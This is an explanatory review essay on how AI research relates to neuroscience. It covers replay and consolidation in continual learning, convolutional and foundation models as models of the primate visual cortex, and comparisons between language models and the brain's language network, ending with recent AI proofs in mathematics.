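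When the DQN's developers switched off replay alone, performance fell to at best about 30 percent of its normal level, according to Kumaran and colleagues. This shows that the DQN needed replay, but it is weak evidence about the hippocampus. The DQN kept exact records and sampled them uniformly, whereas *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for AI agents with several kinds of memory, notes that the hippocampus stores compressed sequences that combine several senses. A later version of the DQN did better by favouring experiences with large temporal-difference errors, which is somewhat closer to animals, whose replay favours rewarded places. The experiments also didn't test forgetting between tasks, because the developers trained a separate network for each game.

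### Protecting old weights

Other methods need no stored examples and instead protect the weights that matter for earlier tasks. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. After training on task A, it estimates how much A depends on each weight, then penalises changes to the important ones during training on task B. This resembles the stabilisation of single synapses, which takes minutes to hours, rather than the transfer of memories between brain regions, which takes days to years.

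The two-weight network shows one limit of the method. Both weights matter equally for A, so the penalty holds both near 0.5. If the penalty counts as much as the error on B, training settles at (0.25, 0.5), which gives 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. A stronger penalty only improves A by making B worse. Reaching (0, 1) would require the second weight to rise as the first falls, and neither task B nor the penalty pushes it up. Larger networks have many more spare weights, so the method works better in them. The method is now also a baseline for newer ones, as in *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026).

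### The theory after 2016

The most serious challenge to the original theory came from an experiment in which Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats to use flavours as cues to where food was hidden in an arena. The rats took several weeks to learn six pairs of flavour and place, but then learned two new pairs from one exposure each. They still needed the hippocampus to learn the new pairs, but the memories survived when the experimenters removed it two days later. Rats did not learn new pairs this quickly in an unfamiliar arena.

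Two days is far too short for the slow transfer that the 1995 paper described. Kumaran and colleagues reply that the penguin simulation covered only new facts that conflict with old ones. In a 2013 simulation, McClelland taught the same kind of network about a new animal, X. The network learned quickly, without disturbing its other knowledge, when X was a bird that could fly, but learning was much slower when X was a bird that could swim but not fly, and avoiding damage again required interleaving. The learning rate was the same in both cases, but the existing weights already suited a flying bird and needed little change.

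The updated theory therefore says that the speed of learning in the neocortex depends on what it has already learned. It also gives the hippocampus a larger role. People who have learned that A goes with B and B with C can often infer the link between A and C within the same session, too early for the neocortex to have absorbed the pairs. Kumaran and colleagues explain this by proposing that the hippocampus can retrieve several separate memories together. They also suggest that it gives extra replay to rare but important events, so that a child who has met many friendly dogs and one dangerous one, for example, does not learn only that dogs are friendly.

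These changes make the theory fit more data but also make it harder to refute, since fast neocortical learning now counts against it only if the new material conflicts with old knowledge. The theory still fits some findings poorly. Evidence suggests that the details of an event depend on the hippocampal region for as long as a person remembers them, which would mean that the neocortex never takes over storing them. The original role of replay has lasted better. According to *Episodic looking* (2026), most models based on the theory store episodes in a fast memory and replay them so that the slow one can learn general structure, much as the 1995 paper proposed.

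### How current AI takes in new knowledge

Companies normally release language models with fixed weights. The quickest way to give such a model new knowledge is to put text into its context, the material it processes at one time. The model can use the text immediately, and because its weights don't change, it doesn't overwrite what it has already learned. But it loses the new knowledge once the text is removed. Context windows can now hold whole books, but their length is still limited.

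An external memory avoids this problem. Software stores notes or documents, searches them for passages relevant to the current question, and copies the best matches into the context. This resembles recalling a whole episode from a partial cue. In 2016, Kumaran and colleagues made a similar comparison for earlier networks that could write to a separate memory.

To change what the model knows without such help, developers have to train it further or train a new one. If they mix old material with the new, they are interleaving. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares a language model's weights to the neocortex and fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, to consolidation during sleep. But the comparison omits the need for interleaving. McClelland and colleagues found that training their network on the penguin alone damaged what it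 had already learned.

Retraining on all past data is often impractical outside language models too. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict machine maintenance at Bosch, where 25 product configurations appeared over five years and the sensor data were too large to keep in full. Continual learning methods, which are designed to learn new tasks in sequence without losing earlier ones, cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

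For language models, *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes existing memory systems as having "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex". They store episodes well but never turn them into knowledge held in the weights. The paper proposes CLAM, which uses a second network to convert a session into a small set of extra weights for the language model in a single pass. CLAM also keeps a store of exact episodes, and its developers found that the two complement each other. Although CLAM adds the weights in one step, the second network must first learn how to produce them. This makes CLAM more like Tse's rats, which learned quickly once they had the right background, than a counterexample to slow learning.

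*Nested Learning*, by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025), replaces the two systems with a range of speeds. It treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, some updated often and others rarely. Its test system, HOPE, gave promising results on continual learning and on reasoning over long texts. *Language Models Need Sleep* adds a consolidation phase to HOPE, in which the model trains on its own outputs to make what it learned from its context a lasting part of its weights. The paper's tests include learning to translate new languages one after another. The developers of Monty, a system based on the Thousand Brains theory, also claim continual learning, by a different method.

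These projects vary a good deal in how much they take from the brain. *EVAF* (2026), another method for moving selected experiences into a model's weights, says that it is inspired by complementary learning systems but is "not a cognitive model". That description seems right for most of these projects. They borrow the division between fast and slow learning, at the most abstract of Marr's levels, and take little from the hippocampus itself.

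The theory's original prediction, that a single slow learner cannot take in new knowledge quickly without damaging the old, was too broad. A network can quickly learn knowledge that fits what it already represents, but the prediction still holds up well for knowledge that conflicts with it. The current practice of keeping weights fixed is only modest support, since companies also have other reasons for it, such as wanting a released model to stay the same as the one they tested. The research systems are better evidence, because their developers set out to make models learn continually and still added a second store or a second speed of learning. A clear counterexample would be a network with one learning rate and no replay that learned conflicting facts from a few exposures and kept its other knowledge intact.

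## Deep networks as models of the visual cortex

People and monkeys can recognise an object within a fraction of a second, whatever its position, size or lighting. In primates this depends on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas running from the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to small edges, while many in IT respond to things such as faces or chairs. Engineers based the layout of their networks on the visual cortex, and neuroscientists later adopted the trained networks as models of it. These neuroscientists claim that brains and networks represent images in similar ways because both have to solve the same problem of recognising objects.

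### From cat neurons to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting bars and edges of light onto a screen. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, fired only when an edge had a particular angle and fell in a particular place. Others, which they named complex cells, also needed the right angle but fired wherever the edge fell within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells that share an angle but differ in position, and that any one of them can make it fire.

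In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a network based on this scheme. It alternates layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, with layers of C-cells, named after complex cells. An S-cell responds to one pattern in a small patch of the layer below, and a C-cell responds when any of several neighbouring S-cells for the same pattern is active. Cells in later layers cover larger patches of the input and respond to more complicated patterns. Fukushima also gave every S-cell for a given pattern the same weights, so the network could recognise in one place what it had learned in another.

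Convolutional neural networks keep this design. A small set of weights, known as a filter, slides across the image, and a pooling step then keeps the largest result in each neighbourhood. For example, if 0 is a dark pixel and 1 a bright one, a filter with the weights −1 and +1 turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 0. Moving the edge one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 1, 0. Pooling over the whole row gives 1 in both cases, so the network detects a change from dark to bright wherever it falls in the row. A uniformly bright row gives 0.

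Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such networks with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 a much larger one, AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry, and most computer vision researchers soon switched to the method.

The small input patches, the alternation of simple and complex cells and the stacking of layers came from the brain, but the shared weights did not. Nobody knows of a way for synapses in one part of the cortex to copy those in another, though neurons across V1 may develop similar filters because they receive similar input. Engineers also added backpropagation and more than a million labelled photographs, and usually left out the many connections that run sideways within a cortical area or back from later areas to earlier ones.

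### How an encoding model works

To compare a network with a brain, researchers fit an encoding model, which maps the activity of the network's units to recorded brain activity. They proceed in five steps:

1. They show an animal thousands of images and record how strongly each neuron responds to each one.
2. They run the same images through a trained network and note the activity of the units in one layer.
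3. For each neuron, they use most of the images to find the weighted sum of unit activities that best matches its responses.
4. They keep those weights fixed, predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. They divide the score by the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach.

Researchers fit only the weighted sum to brain data and leave the network unchanged. They keep this map linear because a sufficiently flexible one could do the visual processing itself, making the network unnecessary.

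The noise ceiling is necessary because a neuron never responds in quite the same way twice. Suppose that its recorded response $y$ is a signal $s$, which depends on the image, plus noise $e$, which doesn't. The reliability of the recording is the share of its variance that comes from the signal, and researchers estimate it by repeating images and checking how well the repeats agree. If reliability is 0.64, even a model that predicts the signal exactly reaches a correlation of only 0.8:

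$$r_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,\, s+e)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_y} = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_y} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$$

A model whose predictions correlate with the data at 0.6 accounts for 0.6², or 36 percent, of the variance. If only 64 percent of the variance is explainable, the model accounts for 0.36/0.64, or 56 percent, of the explainable variance. Some papers instead divide the model's correlation by the highest possible correlation, which here gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking how each was calculated.

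Noise also affects which recording sites are analyzed. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses monkey recordings for 22,248 images, 100 of which the monkeys saw about 30 times each. The analysis keeps only sites with a reliability above 0.3, which leaves 298 of the 576 sites in IT, so its scores describe only the more reliable half of them. The median noise ceiling was 0.71 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other, so the same raw correlation would be closer to the ceiling in the first monkey.

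### The result of 2014 and Brain-Score

The method became widespread after *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) applied it to V4 and IT, where earlier models had done poorly. The researchers showed two monkeys 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces, at varying sizes, positions and angles on unrelated backgrounds. They used electrodes to record from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

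Yamins and colleagues then generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured how well each one categorised the objects and predicted IT. Among networks with randomly chosen settings, the two abilities correlated at 0.55. When they searched for networks that categorised well, without using neural data, the correlation rose to 0.78. The best networks from this search predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting it.

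They next built a larger network that matched human performance on the task. Its top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it was the best match for V4, at 51.7 percent. They had not fitted the network to V4 or specified which layer should correspond to which area, so this ordering is some of the best evidence that the network resembles the visual cortex in its intermediate stages as well as its output. To check whether accurate categorisation alone could explain the match, they also tested a hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of every object's category, which predicted IT much less well than the network did. Task performance and a layered architecture both seem to matter.

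Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, made this kind of test standard. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes its main benchmarks. For V4 and IT, a linear map is fitted on 90 percent of 2,560 images and used to predict neural responses to the rest, and the results are averaged over ten such splits. The V1 and V2 benchmarks use 315 texture images. A behavioural benchmark tests whether a model confuses the same objects as primates do. Brain-Score divides every result by its ceiling, an estimate of the highest score that noise in the data allows.

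The original interpretation of the 2014 result was that learning to categorise objects shapes the ventral stream. Results from later networks have weakened this interpretation. Gokce and Schrimpf found that networks trained without labels, for instance by learning to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, get about the same neural scores as networks trained with labels. Learning some general description of natural images may be enough to reach those scores.

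### Images that control neurons

Predicting responses to ordinary photographs is a fairly easy test of a model, because new photographs resemble the ones it was fitted to. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo set a harder test in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019). They fitted an encoding model to sites in monkey V4 and then used it to design images. Starting from an arbitrary image, they repeatedly changed the pixels in whatever direction raised the predicted response of a chosen site, just as training changes a network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error. The resulting images look like swirling abstract textures.

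When the monkeys saw these images, the chosen sites fired on average about 40 percent more strongly than they had for the best natural images. The researchers also tried to drive one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. They succeeded only partly, but did better than any earlier method, even for sites that respond to overlapping parts of the visual field. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) uses electrical currents instead of images, and a model helps choose where to stimulate the cortex.

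A model that had only learned coincidences in photographs would probably have failed with images so unlike any photograph. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network and V4 respond to similar features. It provides less evidence about mechanism, since different networks can produce the same behaviour.

### Texture and the critique by Bowers and colleagues

Other unusual images expose large differences between networks and people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two, they named the shape 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave the texture 78 percent of the time. The same network gave the shape 81 percent of the time after training on photographs that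 the researchers had repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion parameters reached 87 percent. So the bias depends heavily on training and scale, and isn't a fixed property of artificial networks. (Monty, the system based on the Thousand Brains theory, recognises objects by shape from the start.)

Texture bias also reveals a weakness in encoding models that is central to the critique in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022). Features often occur together in natural photographs, so a network can predict a neuron's responses from a different feature than the one that drives them. Suppose a neuron responds only to a shape, and that in some set of photographs the shape correlates at 0.7 with a certain texture. A network that registers only the texture would explain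 49 percent of the neuron's explainable variance, about what the 2014 network achieved in IT. On images where shape and texture vary independently, it would explain none.

Bowers and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot detect this, because the people who assemble them do not vary one feature at a time to test a hypothesis. They point out that deep networks account for almost none of the findings of psychological experiments on vision that do. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes such an experiment. A network classified objects as well as people did until the experimenters kept an object's parts but swapped which were above and which were below. People then changed their answer, but the network did not. The post adds that researchers have little reason to run such tests, because reviewers reward findings of similarity between networks and humans.

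Defenders of deep networks replied that the critics had offered no alternative model that takes in an image and predicts both brain activity and behaviour. They also argued that a network is a way of stating a hypothesis, so one network's failure doesn't count against all of them. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) see the networks as a general modelling framework that lets psychologists study vision as a whole along with its individual effects. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept much of the criticism but blame the training data and learning rules.

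These replies justify calling deep networks the best available predictors, but they don't show that the networks work like brains, which was the critics' main point. A more useful response is to change the test images. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) describes Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's approach, which is to look for images on which models disagree. In 2020 he and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits, synthesising images that different networks read as different digits and asking people what they saw. Models that had all performed well on ordinary digits now differed clearly, and the one closest to people's answers modelled how each digit gives rise to its images.

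### Better networks stop getting closer to the brain

Deep networks have not kept becoming better models of the brain as engineers improved them, although in 2014 it was reasonable to expect that they would. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) plots Brain-Score results for inferior temporal cortex (IT) against accuracy on ImageNet. The two rose together until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy and explained roughly half of the neural variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted IT less well. A second set of IT recordings showed the same reversal across hundreds of networks. One 2023 network that outperformed humans on ImageNet matched IT no better than a small network designed for phones in 2019.

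Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks use different features. In an online game, people marked the parts of each photograph that mattered for recognising the object, and the researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected a network's decision. Agreement peaked in a network of moderate accuracy and fell steeply in more accurate ones, some of which relied on backgrounds or watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the regions people had marked, the match to IT also improved, which suggests that the choice of features is part of the problem.

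Linsley and colleagues used existing networks, but Gokce and Schrimpf made a cleaner comparison by training more than 600 themselves under controlled conditions. As computing increased, the neural score levelled off at 0.48 rather than declining, while the behavioural score kept rising. Their fitted curve for behaviour approaches a perfect score so slowly that halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computing. Networks can therefore become more like primates in their mistakes without becoming more like them in their neural responses.

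The plateau might reflect the measurements as much as the networks. The largest study so far, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested over 600 networks on eight data sets, which ranged from electrode recordings in monkeys to brain scans in people. On all eight, more training on photographs eventually stopped improving scores. But scores rose steadily with the number of recorded images available for fitting the linear map, which had the largest effect of anything tested. On one monkey data set with 22,248 images, a network reached a noise-corrected correlation of 0.80, or 64 percent of the explainable variance. The figure of 0.48 therefore depends partly on the small number of images in the older benchmarks. The plateau itself is harder to attribute to a shortage of images, since it appeared in every data set, large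 or small.

### Testing the borrowed parts

The comparisons of scale also come close to an ablation of the design that came from Hubel and Wiesel, because vision transformers, now common in computer vision, drop most of it. They cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. According to Gokce and Schrimpf, ordinary convolutional networks match neural data fairly well even before training, and with few training images they match it much better than transformers do. CORnet-S, which adds recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into it, does better still. With enough images, though, all the architectures reach similar scores, and Gokce and colleagues found that transformers can overtake CORnet-S.

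A brain-like layout helps a network, but extra training data can make up for its absence. This matters for biology because animals can't study millions of labelled photographs, and it explains why engineers with plenty of data could abandon convolution. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because the architectures also differ in many other ways.

Testing recurrence may require benchmarks that track a neuron's activity over time, because most benchmarks average it. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) reports recordings from 131 IT sites in two monkeys watching 300-millisecond videos. Networks without recurrence predicted the early responses, at about 90 to 180 milliseconds, but did much worse at 480 to 570 milliseconds. Adding shallow recurrence didn't close the gap. Networks trained on video explained the late responses of some neurons better.

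The clearest test of borrowing a single part of the brain is *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), by Joel Dapello and colleagues. They replaced the first stage of standard convolutional networks with a fixed simulation of V1, with simple cells, complex cells and random variation in firing, and trained the rest as usual. The new networks kept most of the originals' accuracy on normal photographs and outperformed them by 18 percent on a combined test of ordinary image damage and small changes designed to fool a network. This is good evidence that copying a detail of the brain can help a machine, at least against distortions.

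Making a whole network more brain-like has helped less. Gokce and colleagues trained networks further, alternating between brain recordings and photographs. One transformer's average neural score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on photographs fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The small gain in neural score carried over to other data sets, even those made with a different kind of recording.

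### Models trained on neural recordings

All the networks described so far learned a visual task first. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* distinguishes these task-driven models from data-driven ones, which learn directly from pairs of images and neural responses. Some data-driven models are now foundation models, large networks that researchers train on broad data and then adapt to new uses.

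Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. Their model has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to estimate what it could see, and another represents its running and pupil size. A large core turns the video into general features, and a readout combines these features into a prediction for each neuron. The researchers trained the core on data from eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other three parts for each new mouse.

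With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of recording from each new mouse to reach a noise-corrected correlation of 0.65, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with moving dots, noise patterns and other artificial stimuli that were not in the training data. The researchers could run classic experiments on the model, such as finding a neuron's preferred angle, which Hubel and Wiesel had done by trial and error. For strongly tuned neurons, the model's estimate typically fell within 4 degrees of the measured angle.

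Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced individual components of the model. Removing the eye-position component lowered accuracy by 2.3 percent, and removing the behavioural component lowered it by 2.8 percent. The team attributes most of the improvement over earlier models to the amount of data. Little of the model's success therefore comes from any particular idea about the brain. The model covers only mice passively watching a screen.

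Larger projects have followed. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces Meta's TRIBE v2, which predicts human brain scans from video, sound and language. It uses more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, and its predictions are several times as accurate as those of linear encoding models. In *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Weiler reports that Yamins now argues for foundation models of the human brain.

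Neuroscientists disagree about what such models can teach them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. It covers an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

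One argument for these models is that they generalise at all. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* takes their success across animals as a sign that different brains share common elements of activity, much as writers share an alphabet and a grammar. The mouse model's readout weights also contain information about anatomy, though nobody trained the model on anatomy. From these weights alone, Wang and colleagues could identify which of 11 types a neuron belonged to with 32 percent accuracy, against 9 percent by chance. Researchers can also manipulate a model in ways they can't manipulate an animal. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests treating networks as biologists treat fruit flies, as systems to perturb and alter.

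Serre and Pavlick reply that matches with anatomy don't show how a circuit computes, and that neuroscientists risk replacing one black box with another that is similarly complex. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* adds that a compact theory, unlike a large fitted model, can be carried from one field to another. For example, psychologists devised a simple account of decisions in which evidence builds up to a threshold, and it later turned out to describe the rising activity of single neurons in the monkey brain.

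A network that predicts neural responses well can still be a step towards a compact theory, if it can be made small enough. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* did this for V1, using recordings of 29,608 neurons in six mice. It showed that two convolutional layers predicted responses well, and that a very small network could then model each neuron. These networks had so few parts that it was possible to trace how a neuron comes to respond to a pattern in several positions, which Hubel and Wiesel had tried to explain with their wiring diagram. However, V1 is the easiest case, and nobody has yet reduced a model of IT in the same way.

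## Language models, the brain's language areas and thought

Neuroscientists compared language models with the brain's language areas using the same kind of encoding model as in vision research. At first the match looked even closer than in vision, although nobody had designed language models to resemble those areas. The neuroscientists proposed that brains and language models matched because both learn to predict the next word. Other research found that the language areas take little part in reasoning, and some of the same scientists concluded that training on text would more readily teach a machine to use language than to think.

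### Predicting the brain from next-word predictors

A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces its surprise at the token that actually follows:

$$\text{surprise} = -\log_2 p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.82 has a surprise of 0.29 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 6.6 bits. The network also turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a contextual embedding, which depends on the words before it. "Shot" gets different numbers in a sentence about a camera and in one about a bar. Older methods such as GloVe give each word a static embedding, which is the same in every context.

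In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) used encoding models to test how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. Ten people had read short passages in a brain scanner, five had read 52 sentences with electrodes on the surface of the brain, and five had listened to eight stories in a scanner. The researchers analyzed only places in the brain that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. The best model, OpenAI's GPT2-XL, reached almost 100 percent of the noise ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32 percent for the stories.

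These ceilings were low. The highest possible correlation was 0.32 for the passages, compared with 0.82 for recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex. So even a model with a perfect score on the passages would explain only about a tenth of the variation in the raw signal.

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar, made no difference. Models that predicted brain activity better also better predicted how long 180 people took to read each word of a story. The researchers concluded that evolution and learning have optimised the language system for prediction, a claim at the most abstract of Marr's levels. They were surprised that GPT2-XL still averaged about 51 percent with random weights, and took this as a sign that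 its architecture was somewhat brain-like.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, measured people's predictions directly. Fifty people read the transcript of a 30-minute podcast, guessing each of its 5,113 words before seeing it. They were right 28 percent of the time, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6 percent of the time. The share of people who guessed each word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave that word.

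Nine other people, who had epilepsy and electrodes on the surface of the brain, listened to the podcast. Activity in their language areas carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began it. To test whether common word pairs produced this effect, since one word often makes the next one predictable, the researchers removed repeated pairs and replaced the embeddings with random numbers, and the effect remained. The words that GPT-2 predicted wrongly provide stronger evidence. Before such a word, brain activity matched GPT-2's prediction, and afterwards it matched the word that the listeners heard. Activity was also higher about 400 milliseconds after the start of a surprising word.

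Context also improved the predictions. Contextual embeddings predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, compared with 160 for static embeddings. Swapping the contextual embeddings of different occurrences of the same word made the predictions much worse.

This is good evidence that listeners anticipate words, but weaker evidence that the language system's purpose is prediction or that it learns by predicting. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation for the match. A network that learns to predict words has to discover many features of language that are useful for other purposes, and a brain might represent the same features without having learned them by prediction.

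### What sentence length and position explain

Schrimpf and colleagues randomly chose which sentences to test their encoding models on, so they might test a model on the second sentence of a passage after fitting it to the first and third. Brain scans change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so scans taken close together resemble each other. A model can score well just by giving neighbouring sentences similar embeddings, whatever the sentences mean.

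Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how large this effect was. With random splits, a model that used only which passage a sentence came from and how close it was to the others in that passage predicted brain responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did. GPT2-XL's middle layers fitted worst with random splits but best when the researchers held out whole passages.

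The team then tested how much of GPT2-XL's remaining score simple features could explain. The table shows the share of the raw signal's variance that each set of features explained in the passage data, averaged over two experiments.

| Features in the encoding model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 2.2% |
| The same, plus static word embeddings | 3.2% |
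| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 3.5% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.4% |
| GPT2-XL combined with the simpler features | 3.8% |

Sentence length and position also accounted for everything that the untrained GPT2-XL had predicted, which explains the surprising result about architecture. Even with random weights, the network marks each token's position, and the sum of the numbers for all the tokens in a sentence reflects the sentence's length.

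*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the reanalysis to 44 models and all three sets of recordings. With contiguous test data, the link between next-word prediction and brain scores held only when static embeddings were included among the models, and it disappeared among models that use context. GPT-style models, which use only the preceding words, no longer scored higher than models that use the words on both sides. Part of the GPT-style models' earlier advantage on the passages came from representing each sentence by its last token alone, which suits models of that kind. Position and word rate, with static embeddings added for the passages, accounted for more than 80 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in each set of recordings.

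Some of the original findings survived. Models that use context still beat static embeddings on all three sets. Of the 28 studies Hadidi and colleagues reviewed that used other data, only one had split it at random, so they limit their conclusion to those three sets. Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, agreed with the correction in *Open reviews* (2025) but warned against extending it to the whole field. Nastase pointed to a study with scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95, which found that brain scores rise with a model's skill at predicting words. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes also builds up from word to word as the meaning takes shape, so a feature that only tracks word position may pick up part of the process that the researchers want to explain.

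The match between language models and brain activity is better established than its explanation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but that surprise did not explain which model layers fitted best.

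*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. These models got worse at tasks involving grammar and meaning, which the paper takes as evidence that a model must resemble the brain to have a command of language. But removing whatever helps a model predict brain activity would also remove features of grammar and meaning that any competent system needs, so Antonello and Huth's account explains the result equally well.

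### Language without reasoning, and reasoning without language

The brain areas in these studies form the language network, a set of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence that this network does little except process language. It responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, understand computer code or work out what someone else believes. Logic, arithmetic and code instead engage the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task, even when the problem is written in words.

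Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but only studies of damage can show which are necessary for it. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose almost all ability to produce or understand language. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. By contrast, the more extensive the damage to the multiple-demand network, the worse people do on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss appears even on tests that use pictures.

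The evidence from aphasia is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reason in sentences. But it comes from adults who learned to reason while they still had language, so it can't show that a mind could develop these abilities without language. Mahowald and colleagues themselves note that children who gain access to language late are also late to develop social reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that other neuroscientists think this research relies too heavily on brain scans or question the division itself.

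### From grammar to open problems in mathematics

Mahowald and colleagues apply the division to machines by distinguishing formal from functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including its grammar and word meanings. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. A model might correctly use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" and still fail to infer that, if the syntax improves, so do the semantics.

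They argued that learning to predict words gives a model formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. The evidence at the time fitted this view well. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but struggled with three-digit ones. They accepted that a model could in principle learn much about reasoning from text, but expected that models able to use language as people do would need separate parts for the two kinds of competence. Engineers could build these parts in, or they could form during training. They thought building them in was safer.

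Language models stopped being weak at arithmetic long ago. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. In December *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The brain's division of labour between language and thought is no longer a reason to expect systems built on language models to be poor at formal reasoning.

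Whether these results refute the prediction depends on how the models learned to reason. Developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes this as optimising for correct answers, whereas older training optimised for people's preferences between answers. A model trained this way has learned from more than text prediction, so its success doesn't contradict the claim that word prediction alone falls short. Mahowald and colleagues had already observed that developers were turning to more specialised training.

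Anyone who makes this defence must accept that predicting text teaches more about reasoning than the contrast between language and thought suggests. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already produces now and then, so it would have almost nothing to strengthen in a model that had learned nothing about reasoning from text. A model that solved unfamiliar problems reliably after training on text alone would refute the prediction, but the systems that produced the recent proofs almost certainly had further training.

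Tool use is a weaker defence of the prediction. Mahowald and colleagues counted calculators, planners and other outside programs as built-in modules, and expected systems to combine them with language models. Such tools clearly help with many tasks, but OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, the next day. Lean therefore seems to have confirmed a finished argument. If so, no separate reasoning program did the part of the work that the language model was supposed to be bad at.

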